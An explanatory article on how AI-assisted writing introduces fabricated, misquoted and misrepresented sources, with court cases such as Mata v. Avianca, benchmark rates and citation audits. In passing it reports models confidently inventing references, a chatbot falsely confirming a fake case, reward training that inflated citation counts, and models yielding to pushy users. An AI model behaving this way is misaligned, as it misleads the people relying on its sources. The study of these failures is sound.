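# Workflows that keep people responsible for sources in AI-assisted writing

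## How false sources get into AI-assisted writing, and who answers for them

AI-assisted writing means drafting documents with help from a large language model, a program such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that generates text from statistical patterns in a very large body of earlier writing. Lawyers use these programs for briefs, reporters for articles, academics for papers, and civil servants for reports and decisions. All these documents rely on sources. A judge who reads a brief assumes that the cited cases exist and that the lawyer describes the rulings accurately, and a doctor who reads a review article trusts its citations in much the same way.

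Language models can break readers' trust in sources in several ways. A draft may cite a case or paper that does not exist (a fabricated citation), put quotation marks around words that nobody wrote (a false quotation), or cite a real source for a claim it does not support (a misrepresented source). More generally, false content that a model presents as fact is called hallucination. Courts, publishers, newsrooms and universities have responded with rules, signed statements and checks. How useful these are depends on where the errors come from and which ones each measure can catch. A check that removes invented sources may not reduce the number of misrepresented sources, and may even increase it.

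### Why a model writes references to works that do not exist

A language model generates text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and selects one of the likelier ones. It generates references the same way, and unless the developer has attached a search tool, it does so without consulting a library catalogue or a database of cases.

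Citations follow a very regular format. An American case citation, for example, consists of two party names, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. After training on many thousands of examples, a model reproduces that format almost perfectly. It learns the particulars far less reliably, such as which volume goes with which parties in a case that few people ever discussed. So when a draft reaches a point where a citation belongs, the model gets the format right and fills in whatever names and numbers are probable there.

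Models can make up part of a reference even when the rest is correct. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and had 26 models supply it without web search. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it gave the correct journal in 97.1% of cases and the correct year in 95.8%, but the correct list of authors in only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the model had typically named the first author correctly and made up the rest. Fifty of the passages had been published with a fabricated reference, but the models were not repeating those fakes, as the titles they produced bore little resemblance to the printed ones.

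Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models have an incentive to guess rather than leave a blank. Most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that admits uncertainty, as in a school exam. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people whose ratings shape a model's later training often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. In a training experiment reported in *Better Call Reward* (2026), the scoring rule gave credit for legal citations, and the number of citation patterns per answer rose about tenfold. All twelve case names in a sample of answers after training had the correct form, including *Bowers v. Hardy*, which looks like a garbled version of the Supreme Court's *Bowers v. Hardwick*.

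The risk of false sources seems highest for obscure topics. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about fictitious artworks and papers and about real but little-known ones. The models declined to answer more often when the item was fictitious. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure real work leaves a faint trace in the training data, enough that a guess might be right. This is a problem for specialists, who often cite little-known works.

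False references are hard to notice in a fluent draft. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes phantom references as correctly formatted, suited to their context and nearly indistinguishable from genuine ones without an independent check. Before AI writing tools, a complete citation with a page number was at least weak evidence that somebody had opened the source, but it provides no such evidence in generated text.

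### Five kinds of citation error

In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson sorted the errors that US courts had found in real filings into five types. An imaginary case, *Harlow v. Pike*, illustrates the differences. Suppose that it begins on page 210 of volume 88 of the Northern Reports, also imaginary, and that on page 214 the court rules that a landlord must give a tenant "thirty days' written notice" before eviction.

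| Error | Invented example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | A brief cites *Dunmore v. Castle Estates*, volume 91, page 340. There is no such case. | A database lookup |
| Case-name mismatch | A brief cites *Harlow v. Pike*, volume 88, page 455. A shipping case with other parties begins on that page. | A database lookup of both name and number |
| Wrong page reference | A brief cites page 231 of *Harlow* for the notice rule, which is on page 214. | The opinion, in a copy with official page numbers |
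| Misquotation | A brief quotes *Harlow* as requiring "thirty days' prior notice in writing". | The opinion, word against word |
| Misrepresented content | A brief cites *Harlow* for the rule that a landlord may evict without notice after one missed payment. | Reading the opinion |

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a lookup is enough to catch a non-existent case or a mismatched name, while catching wrong pages, misquotations and misrepresented content requires access to the opinion itself. Even a lookup needs some care, because a false citation can carry a real case's number. One generated citation in the Princeton study read "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but that number belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Someone who searched for the number alone would find a real decision and miss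 the error unless they also read the name. Topaz and colleagues found a similar mismatch in science, where the exact title of a real cardiovascular study was attached to the identifier of an orthodontics paper. A search that finds nothing is strong grounds for suspicion but not proof, since no index is complete.

Misrepresented content takes the most work to detect. A Pennsylvania lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real 2007 decision, for a point about proving defamatory words that does not appear in the opinion. The case name, volume and court were all correct, so checking them would not have revealed the error. Lawyers were overstating precedents long before chatbots, and honest readers can disagree about what a case stands for, though not about whether it exists.

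### How often current models do it

Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive default models for free ChatGPT users. They checked more than 8,000 case citations from the responses against CourtListener, a free archive of court opinions, and Westlaw, a subscription database. The GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o version from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the newest model tested, from November 2025. These are minimum figures because the count covers only non-existent cases and mismatched names. Newer models also put more citations into each document and drew on less famous cases, which take longer to check.

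GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and the strongest models of late 2026 do much better on at least one task. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) had 33 models answer questions of Thai law from memory and checked whether every statute section they cited exists. All 6,157 sections that Claude Fable 5.1 cited exist. Claude Fable 5.2 made up one of its 4,940 citations, and Gemini 4 Argon one of its 3,692. The rate was 0.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra. The worst model, the small Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, made up 53%, so no single rate describes all AI models. Statutes are an easy test, however, because a country has only one statute book, which many pages reprint, and a wrong guess at a section number in a long code will often match a real section and pass the check.

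Models did far worse with scientific papers, though the models tested were somewhat older. In the biomedical experiment, which ran in April and July 2026, the five models released that year fabricated 35.3% of their answers. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of all 26 models, at 10.2%, but it also declined 52.1% of the requests, and 21.3% of the references it supplied were fabricated. GPT-5.5 got every field right in 48.1% of its answers. The set-up was harsh, because the prompt demanded a complete reference and most of the passages had never had a genuine one in that place. Nobody has measured how much of the gap between Thai statutes and biomedical papers comes from this set-up, how much from the difference in models and how much from the size of the medical literature.

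News of a Stanford study points towards the more optimistic figure. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more", November 2026) that the researchers reran well-known tests on twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 and found that the newest hardly ever invent references, though he gives no rates.

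But invented sources are only part of the problem, and perhaps by now the smaller part. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports on 5,140 citations by 15 models. Only 1.6% pointed to a law that does not exist, while another 45.2% pointed to a real law that did not support the claim. An AI grader sorted the citations, and on a subset, its verdicts matched those of a three-person legal team 91% of the time. The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for Nemotron 49B. Across all models combined, checking only whether each cited law exists would have caught about one bad citation in thirty.

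Web search shifts the balance the same way. In *HalluHard*, a test made up of deliberately difficult questions about research papers, search cut the share of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%. The share of claims whose content the source did not support fell proportionally much less, from 73.8% to 51.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 improved more on this second measure, from 83.9% to 29.5%, but that still leaves many real sources attached to the wrong statements. Fan and colleagues trace part of this to PDFs that the models could find but not open, a fault that developers can repair. Models with search also still invent some sources. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten models and research agents from 2024 and 2025 that had web access, and found that 3% to 13%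 of the web addresses they cited had probably never existed.

### From draft to detection: Mata v. Avianca

People could normally stop a chatbot's false source at several points before it reaches the reader. People draft the document, find the sources, check them and sign the document before it goes to a court, a journal or the public. After that, only outsiders can catch the error. The false sources in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first widely known failure, went through all these stages.

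Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart. His lawyer Steven Schwartz wrote a brief opposing dismissal and, in the same step, used ChatGPT to find precedents. Six of the decisions in the brief did not exist. Schwartz tried to check one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, by asking ChatGPT whether it was a real case. The reply was that it was real and could be found in the standard legal databases. That answer came from the same process as the citation, so it added no evidence. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca, who had not read the cases, signed the brief.

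Avianca's lawyers could not find the decisions and told the judge, who ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them. Mata's lawyers filed purported texts of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024) quotes the judge, P. Kevin Castel, on "bogus judicial decisions" with "bogus quotes and bogus internal citations". In June 2023 he fined Mata's two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly.

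The case was one of many. Liu and colleagues have since identified more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that judges' own orders are among the documented cases. When filers don't check their sources, opposing counsel, law clerks and judges have to do it, and they start from scratch because they didn't choose the sources.

### Who answers for a false source

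Judge Castel could rely on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, without needing a rule about AI. Rule 11 requires a lawyer, or a party who has none, to sign every paper in a federal civil case. Whoever presents the paper to the court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The duty of inquiry dates from 1983. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court called the signer's responsibility personal and nondelegable. Since a 1993 amendment, the law firm normally shares the liability. A lawyer is therefore as responsible for a citation copied from a chatbot as for one copied from a junior's memo. LoDuca was liable even though he had not used ChatGPT himself.

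Professional ethics lead to the same conclusion. In July 2024, the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies the profession's existing model rules to generative AI. Under the rule on competence, a lawyer must understand the tool's limits and verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers could disagree about how much checking an internal memo needs, but there is little room for argument over a court filing, because the duty of candour requires the lawyer to review the citations before filing and correct any false statement of law. Managing lawyers must also set policies and supervise the people who use the tools. The opinion is advisory, and the states remain responsible for discipline.

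Outside the courts, the duty to answer for sources is just as old but usually isn't tied to a signature. In a newsroom, the reporter named in the byline and the editor who approved the story answer for its quotations, and the publisher carries the legal risk if a false quotation defames someone. In science, all the authors answer for a paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose criteria many medical journals follow, asks every author to accept accountability for the whole work, and it bars chatbots from authorship because they cannot bear responsibility. Topaz and colleagues follow this custom in their paper, disclosing that they used Claude for editing and analysis code and stating that they "take full responsibility for the content of the publication".

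In government, the official who signs a decision answers for its reasons, and in parliamentary systems a minister answers to parliament for what the department publishes. A minister who presents a long report probably hasn't opened any of the works it cites, and may not know whether a civil servant, a consultant or a chatbot added the citations.

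## What case counts and reference audits show

Tests of models measure how often a program invents a source, but not how many invented sources get past the people responsible and end up in a filed brief or a published paper. For courts, the main evidence is a collection of decisions in which a judge noticed false material. For science, researchers look up the references of published papers in bulk and count those that match no known work.

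### The court database

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting court decisions in April 2025 because he could find little data on AI hallucinations in law. He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). His collection, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which the court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though Charlotin also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI.

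The database therefore counts decisions, not false citations or penalties. A brief with one fake case adds one entry, as does a brief with thirty, and some entries record only a warning. Charlotin labels the errors in each entry by type. The entry for *R (Munir) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, a British decision of November 2025, lists one fabricated and four misrepresented authorities.

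The total has more than tripled in a year. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. Fortune (2026) reported 1,459 in late May. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) found 2,184 in October, and Robert gives 2,334 as of 23 November.

Yet the quarterly figures for 2026 are falling. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He largely credits better AI models and tools, which fits the lower rates of invention in the newest models. But the fall may partly reflect delays in finding cases. The four figures total 1,390, so if they go by date of decision, the other 944 entries date from before 2026. The database held only about 712 entries in late December 2025, so Charlotin would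 have found more than 200 of those older decisions later. He will probably find more from recent months too, which could offset some or all of the 86-case drop from the first quarter to the third.

Vaquill downloaded the data on 12 October and counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 concerned lawyers. No law firm's checking policy could have prevented the 885 entries about people representing themselves. But the entries involving lawyers have risen steeply, from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to the download.

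About two thirds of Charlotin's cases are American, but this is weak evidence of where the problem is worst, because the coverage is strongest where court records are easiest to reach. Counts also depend on which cases they include. Lee's separate British count, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached its hundredth case in October, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

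### Signs of a shift towards subtler errors

If lawyers now catch invented cases but miss misrepresented ones, misrepresented cases should make up a larger share of the errors in court. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit described such a shift in February 2026, writing that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites this passage as evidence that the errors are getting harder to spot.

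That is a judicial impression rather than a measurement. Counting Charlotin's error labels by year would test it better, but Vaquill's breakdown covers parties, tools and areas of law, not types of error.

Even that count would probably understate a shift from fabricated to misrepresented sources. A judge who finds that a cited case does not exist has strong grounds to suspect a chatbot. When the case is real but the brief misdescribes it, the judge may see only the kind of bad argument lawyers have always made, and a decision that never mentions AI stays out of the database. Such a shift could therefore reduce the number of entries even if the number of unreliable briefs stayed the same. The falling quarterly figures are as consistent with this explanation as with Charlotin's.

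### Looking up references by the million

A reference audit begins with a program that extracts the reference list from each paper and searches for every title in catalogues of scholarly work. The references it fails to find are hard to classify, because some are fabricated but others are real works that the catalogues lack, or real titles that the program garbled when it read the PDF.

The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed biomedical articles, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post manuscripts before peer review. A first search matched 95.1% of the references. Zhao and colleagues then used a language model to remove entries that were not academic works, and searched again with cleaned-up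 titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. They looked for the remaining references in Google Scholar.

Zhao and colleagues found unmatched references even in papers written before ChatGPT existed. The share was fairly stable until late 2022, so they treated it as ordinary error and attributed only the later excess to language models. By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which holds working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities. If those trends continued to December, the four collections would have added 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. Nearly two thirds of the monthly total behind that projection comes from PubMed Central, where Zhao and colleagues examined only a tenth of the papers.

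This method doesn't require anyone to decide whether a particular reference is fake. But anything else that made references harder to match after 2022, such as slow indexing of very recent work, would also count as hallucination. Zhao and colleagues do have some evidence that AI is responsible, because arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44).

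They consider their estimate a lower bound, because they checked only titles. A reference with a real title and invented authors passes their check. An invented title that has already spread may also pass, because they accepted a work as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it. They also found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that exist only because other papers cite them.

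A second audit of PubMed Central, published in *The Lancet* by Topaz's group, arrived at a far lower figure than Zhao and colleagues did. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the two. The Lancet audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. It found that one paper in 2,828 was affected in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues' rate for August 2025 works out at about one hallucinated reference for every seven PubMed Central papers.

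Clustering cannot explain a gap that wide. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports that 91% of the affected papers in the Lancet audit had only one or two fabricated references. More likely, the gap exists because Topaz's group checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, the standard identifiers for papers, and many invented references presumably have neither. Both audits show the rate rising, but its level remains very uncertain.

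### How many alarms are false

Other auditors examine the unmatched references by hand. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) did this in *HalluCitation Matters* for all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on language processing. From about 740,000 references, they selected those mentioning these conferences or arXiv and flagged any whose title was less than 90% similar to every title in their databases. That gave them 2,950 papers to check.

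Sakai and colleagues counted a reference as hallucinated if they could not find the work, or if the nearest match differed in at least two important details, such as title and authors. By that standard, 295 papers were affected, one in ten of those flagged. The share of all papers affected rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, and reached 3.7% at EMNLP in late 2025. These are minimum figures, since the search skipped references to most journals and books. They stopped checking a paper once they had found one false reference, so they report no rate per reference.

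False alarms were just as common elsewhere. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, confirmed 30 of 464 suspicious references, in 14 papers. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-audited 50 survey papers about AI and found 13 fabrications among the 326 references that needed a closer look. The 13 fabrications made up 0.144% of checkable references, about a hundredth of the rate first reported.

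In all three studies, at least nine in ten flags did not lead to a confirmed false reference. An automated count with neither a baseline nor a second check probably reflects the catalogue more than the authors. The number of flags in a paper is more informative. Sakai and colleagues confirmed a false reference in 5% of papers with one flag and in 61% of those with four.

### Why two scans of NeurIPS disagree

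Two teams have published very different figures for the 2025 papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The first team was from GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and false citations. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues listed 100 hallucinated references in 53 papers, about 1% of the papers scanned. In July 2026 Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem published *Phantom References*, for which they ran a program called RefChecker on accepted papers from NeurIPS, two other machine-learning conferences (ICLR and ICML) and the computer-security conference USENIX Security. At NeurIPS and USENIX Security, roughly one paper in twenty contained at least two references that were probably hallucinated.

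| | GPTZero | RefChecker |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as false | Invented works, and real works with altered titles or authors, down to a wrongly guessed first name | Non-existent works, and real works with a substantially wrong list of authors |
| What happens to a flagged reference | A staff member examines it | A web search looks for it again |
| When a paper counts as affected | It has a reference on the published list of 100 | It has at least two likely false references |
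| Result for NeurIPS 2025 | 53 of 4,841 papers | About one paper in twenty |

The definitions explain little of the gap, since GPTZero's is if anything the wider one. What GPTZero chose to publish matters more. Shmatko and colleagues write that they discovered hundreds of hallucinated references, but they list exactly 100. The 1% figure counts only the papers on that list, so it is a minimum. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, so one in twenty would be about 265 papers, with at least 530 false references between them. GPTZero's "hundreds" could include that many, so the two scans may agree much better than their headline figures suggest.

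Part of the gap may still be real. GPTZero's reviewers looked for errors typical of AI and left out those a person might plausibly make. RefChecker counts a wrong author list whatever the cause, so its total may include some careless copying by humans. GPTZero also has a commercial interest in the problem. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reports that ICLR has hired the company to check submissions.

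*GhostCite* (2026) reports invalid or fabricated citations in 1.07% of 56,381 papers from leading AI and security conferences. That figure is an average over 2020 to 2025, and nearly half of that period came before ChatGPT, so its apparent agreement with GPTZero doesn't support a rate of 1% for 2025 alone.

Even a confirmed entry does not show how the author worked. After GPTZero published its list, one paper's authors replied that a mistake had occurred when the reference was generated, and named the real article they had meant. The NeurIPS board suggested to Goldman that some authors may have given a chatbot a partial description of a work and asked for a formatted reference. An author who read the article and had a chatbot write the entry needs a different remedy from one who asked the chatbot for something to cite, but their reference lists can look the same.

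### What the figures leave out

All these audits test whether a reference exists or whether its details are right. None tests whether the source supports the sentence that cites it, although Zhao and colleagues consider misrepresented sources the more common problem.

Audits that check only whether references exist leave a serious gap for anyone judging a workflow. A research group could look up every reference before submission and replace each nonexistent one with a real paper on a similar topic, without reading it. The audit would then find no false references, but readers would be no better off, and might be worse off, because the errors would be harder to find.

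Court counts also can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers draft with AI or how many false citations go unnoticed. If AI-assisted filings doubled while the share with a false citation halved, the count would stay the same. Judges and opposing lawyers who have read about *Mata v. Avianca* are also more likely to look up an unfamiliar case, which raises the count even if what lawyers file doesn't change. The audits of papers include the total number of papers, but not the number written with AI.

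The records also contain almost nothing about working methods. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 466 list the AI tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified", and the database has no column for whether the firm required a citation check. If a firm's check catches every false citation, the firm never appears in the database. Trends in the database therefore cannot show whether firms' policies work or whether sanctions deter.

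Zhao and colleagues come closest to measuring a safeguard, because they could examine some of what it stopped, 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025 the rate of hallucinated references in these manuscripts was 2.2%, about 4.5 times that of accepted manuscripts, yet an estimated 78.8% of all non-existent references still got past the moderators. But the moderators were not checking reference lists, so these figures measure how often false references appear in papers that are weak in other ways.

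They also checked the published journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv manuscripts with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. This gives little evidence that journals check references, but the sample includes only papers that a journal accepted. It leaves out any paper that an editor rejected because of its references and no other journal accepted.

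Comparing organisations that have a control with those that don't would also not show whether the control works, because the organisations differ in other ways. On arXiv, senior authors on papers with hallucinated references had published 62.1% fewer earlier papers than senior authors on similar papers without them, and small teams had higher rates of hallucinated references than large ones. A well-staffed laboratory is probably more likely to require a citation check, but it would probably also have fewer hallucinated references without one, so a simple comparison would attribute the effect of experience to the check.

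### Designing a fair test

A fair test would randomly assign writers to workflows. One group might draft with an AI system and then open every source before handing in the work, while another used the same system on the same tasks with their usual checks. The analysis should count all writers in their assigned groups, even those who skipped the check, because a check that busy people skip is less effective in practice. A third group writing without AI would show how many errors people make on their own.

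Reviewers who don't know which group produced a document would have to open its sources and record fabricated citations, false quotations and misrepresented sources separately. Otherwise a workflow that turned one kind of error into another would look like a success. The reviewers should also record how long the work took and count the correct citations, because writers can reduce their errors by citing less.

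The number of documents needed is a practical obstacle to a trial, at least for rare errors. Suppose that one document in a hundred contains a fabricated citation and that a control halves the rate. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need about 4,700 documents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If one document in five misrepresents a source and the control halves that rate, about 200 per group would be enough, but someone would have to read the sources to find the errors.

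## Why human reviewers miss false sources

Nearly every control on false sources depends at some point on a person who compares a draft with the sources it cites. Even a conscientious reviewer can miss many errors. Two habits of mind explain much of this, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or against contrary evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem the machine did not flag. For a lawyer, filing a case that a chatbot invented is an error of commission, and overlooking a misquotation because a reference-checking program passed the brief is an error of omission. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026)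 summarises a 2010 review by the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed automation bias to limited attention. In their studies from aviation, medicine and the military, people were especially likely to skip independent checks when they had a lot else to think about.

Confirmation bias is people's tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support what they already believe or have written. It also occurs without AI, and it can affect even people who open the source.

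Suppose a chatbot's draft misrepresents a hypothetical case, *Harlow v. Pike*, by citing it for the rule that a landlord may evict without notice after one missed payment. A reviewer with automation bias looks up the case, sees that the name, volume and page are right, and moves on. A reviewer with confirmation bias searches the opinion for "missed payment" and finds a paragraph where the judge sets out the landlord's argument. That paragraph matches the draft, so the reviewer stops reading just before the judge rejects the argument.

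An order to open every source would help the reviewer who only looked up the case's name, but not the one who opened the case looking for agreement with the brief. The second reviewer needs a different procedure, such as writing down what the case decides before reading what the brief says about it. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on an AI's recommendation when they must make their own decision before seeing it, though that evidence comes from decision-making tasks rather than citation checks.

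Asking a second AI to confirm the first invites both biases. The writer delegates the check to another machine, and probably words the question to invite a "yes". A different model is less likely than the original to repeat the same invention, but users can persuade it to change its answer. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) measured how often models give in to users who are wrong. GPT-6 Luna Pro did so 0.7% of the time in the neutral condition, 14% when the user offered a citation and 21% when the user persisted. Offering a citation also raised the rate at which the model gave in to users who were right, from 5% to 70%, so giving in was often correct. But a writer who insists that a case exists and supplies a citation for it is applying the same kinds of pressure that made the model give in more often.

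Models also detect some fakes much less reliably than others. Rao and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.2 tried to identify false references. Its F1 score, which combines the share of fakes it found with the share of flagged references that were fake, fell from 96% on generated examples to 33% on real-world ones.

### How often people look at the sources

In most experiments, people rarely look at the references in an AI's answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer. They randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one or five. Some of those who saw citations got relevant links, and others got links from earlier participants' questions. Participants could hover over a citation to see its web address, but they used the mouse to check citations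 in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%), and more than half of them never checked at all.

Citations raised trust even when the links were random, although relevant links raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but the study's design cannot show whether checking lowered their trust or they checked because they already had doubts.

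These participants earned two dollars and had little reason to care whether an answer was right. But the rate was not much higher in a smaller study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), where 12 undergraduates were explicitly asked to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The instructions did not mention references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering over references and 12% for clicking them. Satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few for a precise estimate.

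Whether a false source is caught may depend more on who is checking than on the material. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants answered six questions and could consult a chatbot, the chatbot's links and ordinary web sources. Most went to one extreme or the other, with 82 people consulting web sources outside the chatbot for all six questions and 63 for none. If reviewers behave the same way, the share of false sources a firm catches depends heavily on who is assigned to check the brief.

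People's own accounts of their checking are more favorable, but few claim to be thorough. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 American AI users, in which 14 said they always verified a chatbot's answers and 39 said they never did. Just over half said one reason they checked was that they were passing the information on to others.

### Links, warnings and deadlines

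Source links appear to help people who use them to check the evidence. In the preregistered experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), clickable sources made participants less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones. Explanations from the AI increased reliance on its answers, including the wrong ones. The result for links is compatible with Ding and colleagues' result, since a link can still reassure readers who never click it.

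Confidence labels look less promising. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with a confidence rating, source labels, both or neither. The labels slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. The experiment measured people's opinions of the chatbot and did not test whether the labels led them to check its answers. In a separate interview, one user took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer, so she did not have to.

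Warnings sometimes work. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a Boston University experiment in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. Students who read the warning about summaries were significantly more likely to verify them, but the warning about mathematics had no significant effect. Some students said that the time limit, set to imitate a real deadline, reduced how much they checked. The article gives no effect sizes, but of the warning studies, this one most resembles the work of a citation checker.

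A warning can also change people's attitudes without protecting them from a particular falsehood. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people in which an advance warning lowered trust in AI-generated information generally but did not significantly reduce a misleading article's influence on participants' reasoning. A plain disclaimer had no effect. Participants were asked to reason about an article's claims and did not have to check its references.

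Evidence on time and effort also comes mostly from other tasks. Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people short reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant that was right on some and wrong on others, without telling them which. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* reports that, compared with working alone, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. The difference between the two conditions was large by the usual convention (Cohen's *h* = 0.81). The pattern persisted under time pressure, and also when people received both cash for correct answers and feedback on each answer. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors.

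Even a little extra work can also make reviewers less likely to correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed data labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took more effort. A citation checker can accept a reference with no work, but has to find a replacement or rewrite the sentence after rejecting one.

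Experts doing their own work seem better at resisting wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images and then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure did not change that rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the experts must have given in more than 7% of the time when it was wrong.

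*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the same contrast across 13 studies. Nine found automation bias, but mostly among online workers with no stake in the outcome or experts doing unfamiliar tasks. The four that did not find it all had experts doing realistic work. The laboratory figures therefore probably overstate how readily a lawyer would accept a doubtful case in her own field. They may better predict how she would treat the fortieth citation in an unfamiliar field, late in the evening. In a study of news judgements reported by MIT News, one participant in five gradually stopped relying on their own judgement and passively accepted the AI's guidance.

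### What makes a false reference convincing

GPTZero's list of 100 false references in NeurIPS 2025 papers is a sample of what expert readers miss, since three to five reviewers had examined each paper. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classifies each reference by a main fault and a secondary one.

| Fault | As main fault | As secondary fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented work | 66 | 1 |
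| Mixture of real and false details | 27 | 3 |
| Working link or identifier that belongs to another paper | 4 | 29 |
| Unfilled template | 2 | 4 |
| Invented title that suits the field | 1 | 63 |

The secondary faults best explain why the references look right. Ansari matches them to three shortcuts a hurried reviewer might take. If the reviewer checks whether the title suits the subject, most of the fakes pass. "Leveraging large language models for financial forecasting" is what a reader would expect to find in an AI paper. If the reviewer checks whether the link works, a reference with a borrowed identifier passes. One reference to a supposed paper on few-shot learning carried a valid arXiv number that belonged to a different paper by different authors. If the reviewer checks whether the names are familiar, references that mix real and false details pass. One listed nine engineers who had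 published together in 2020, but under another title.

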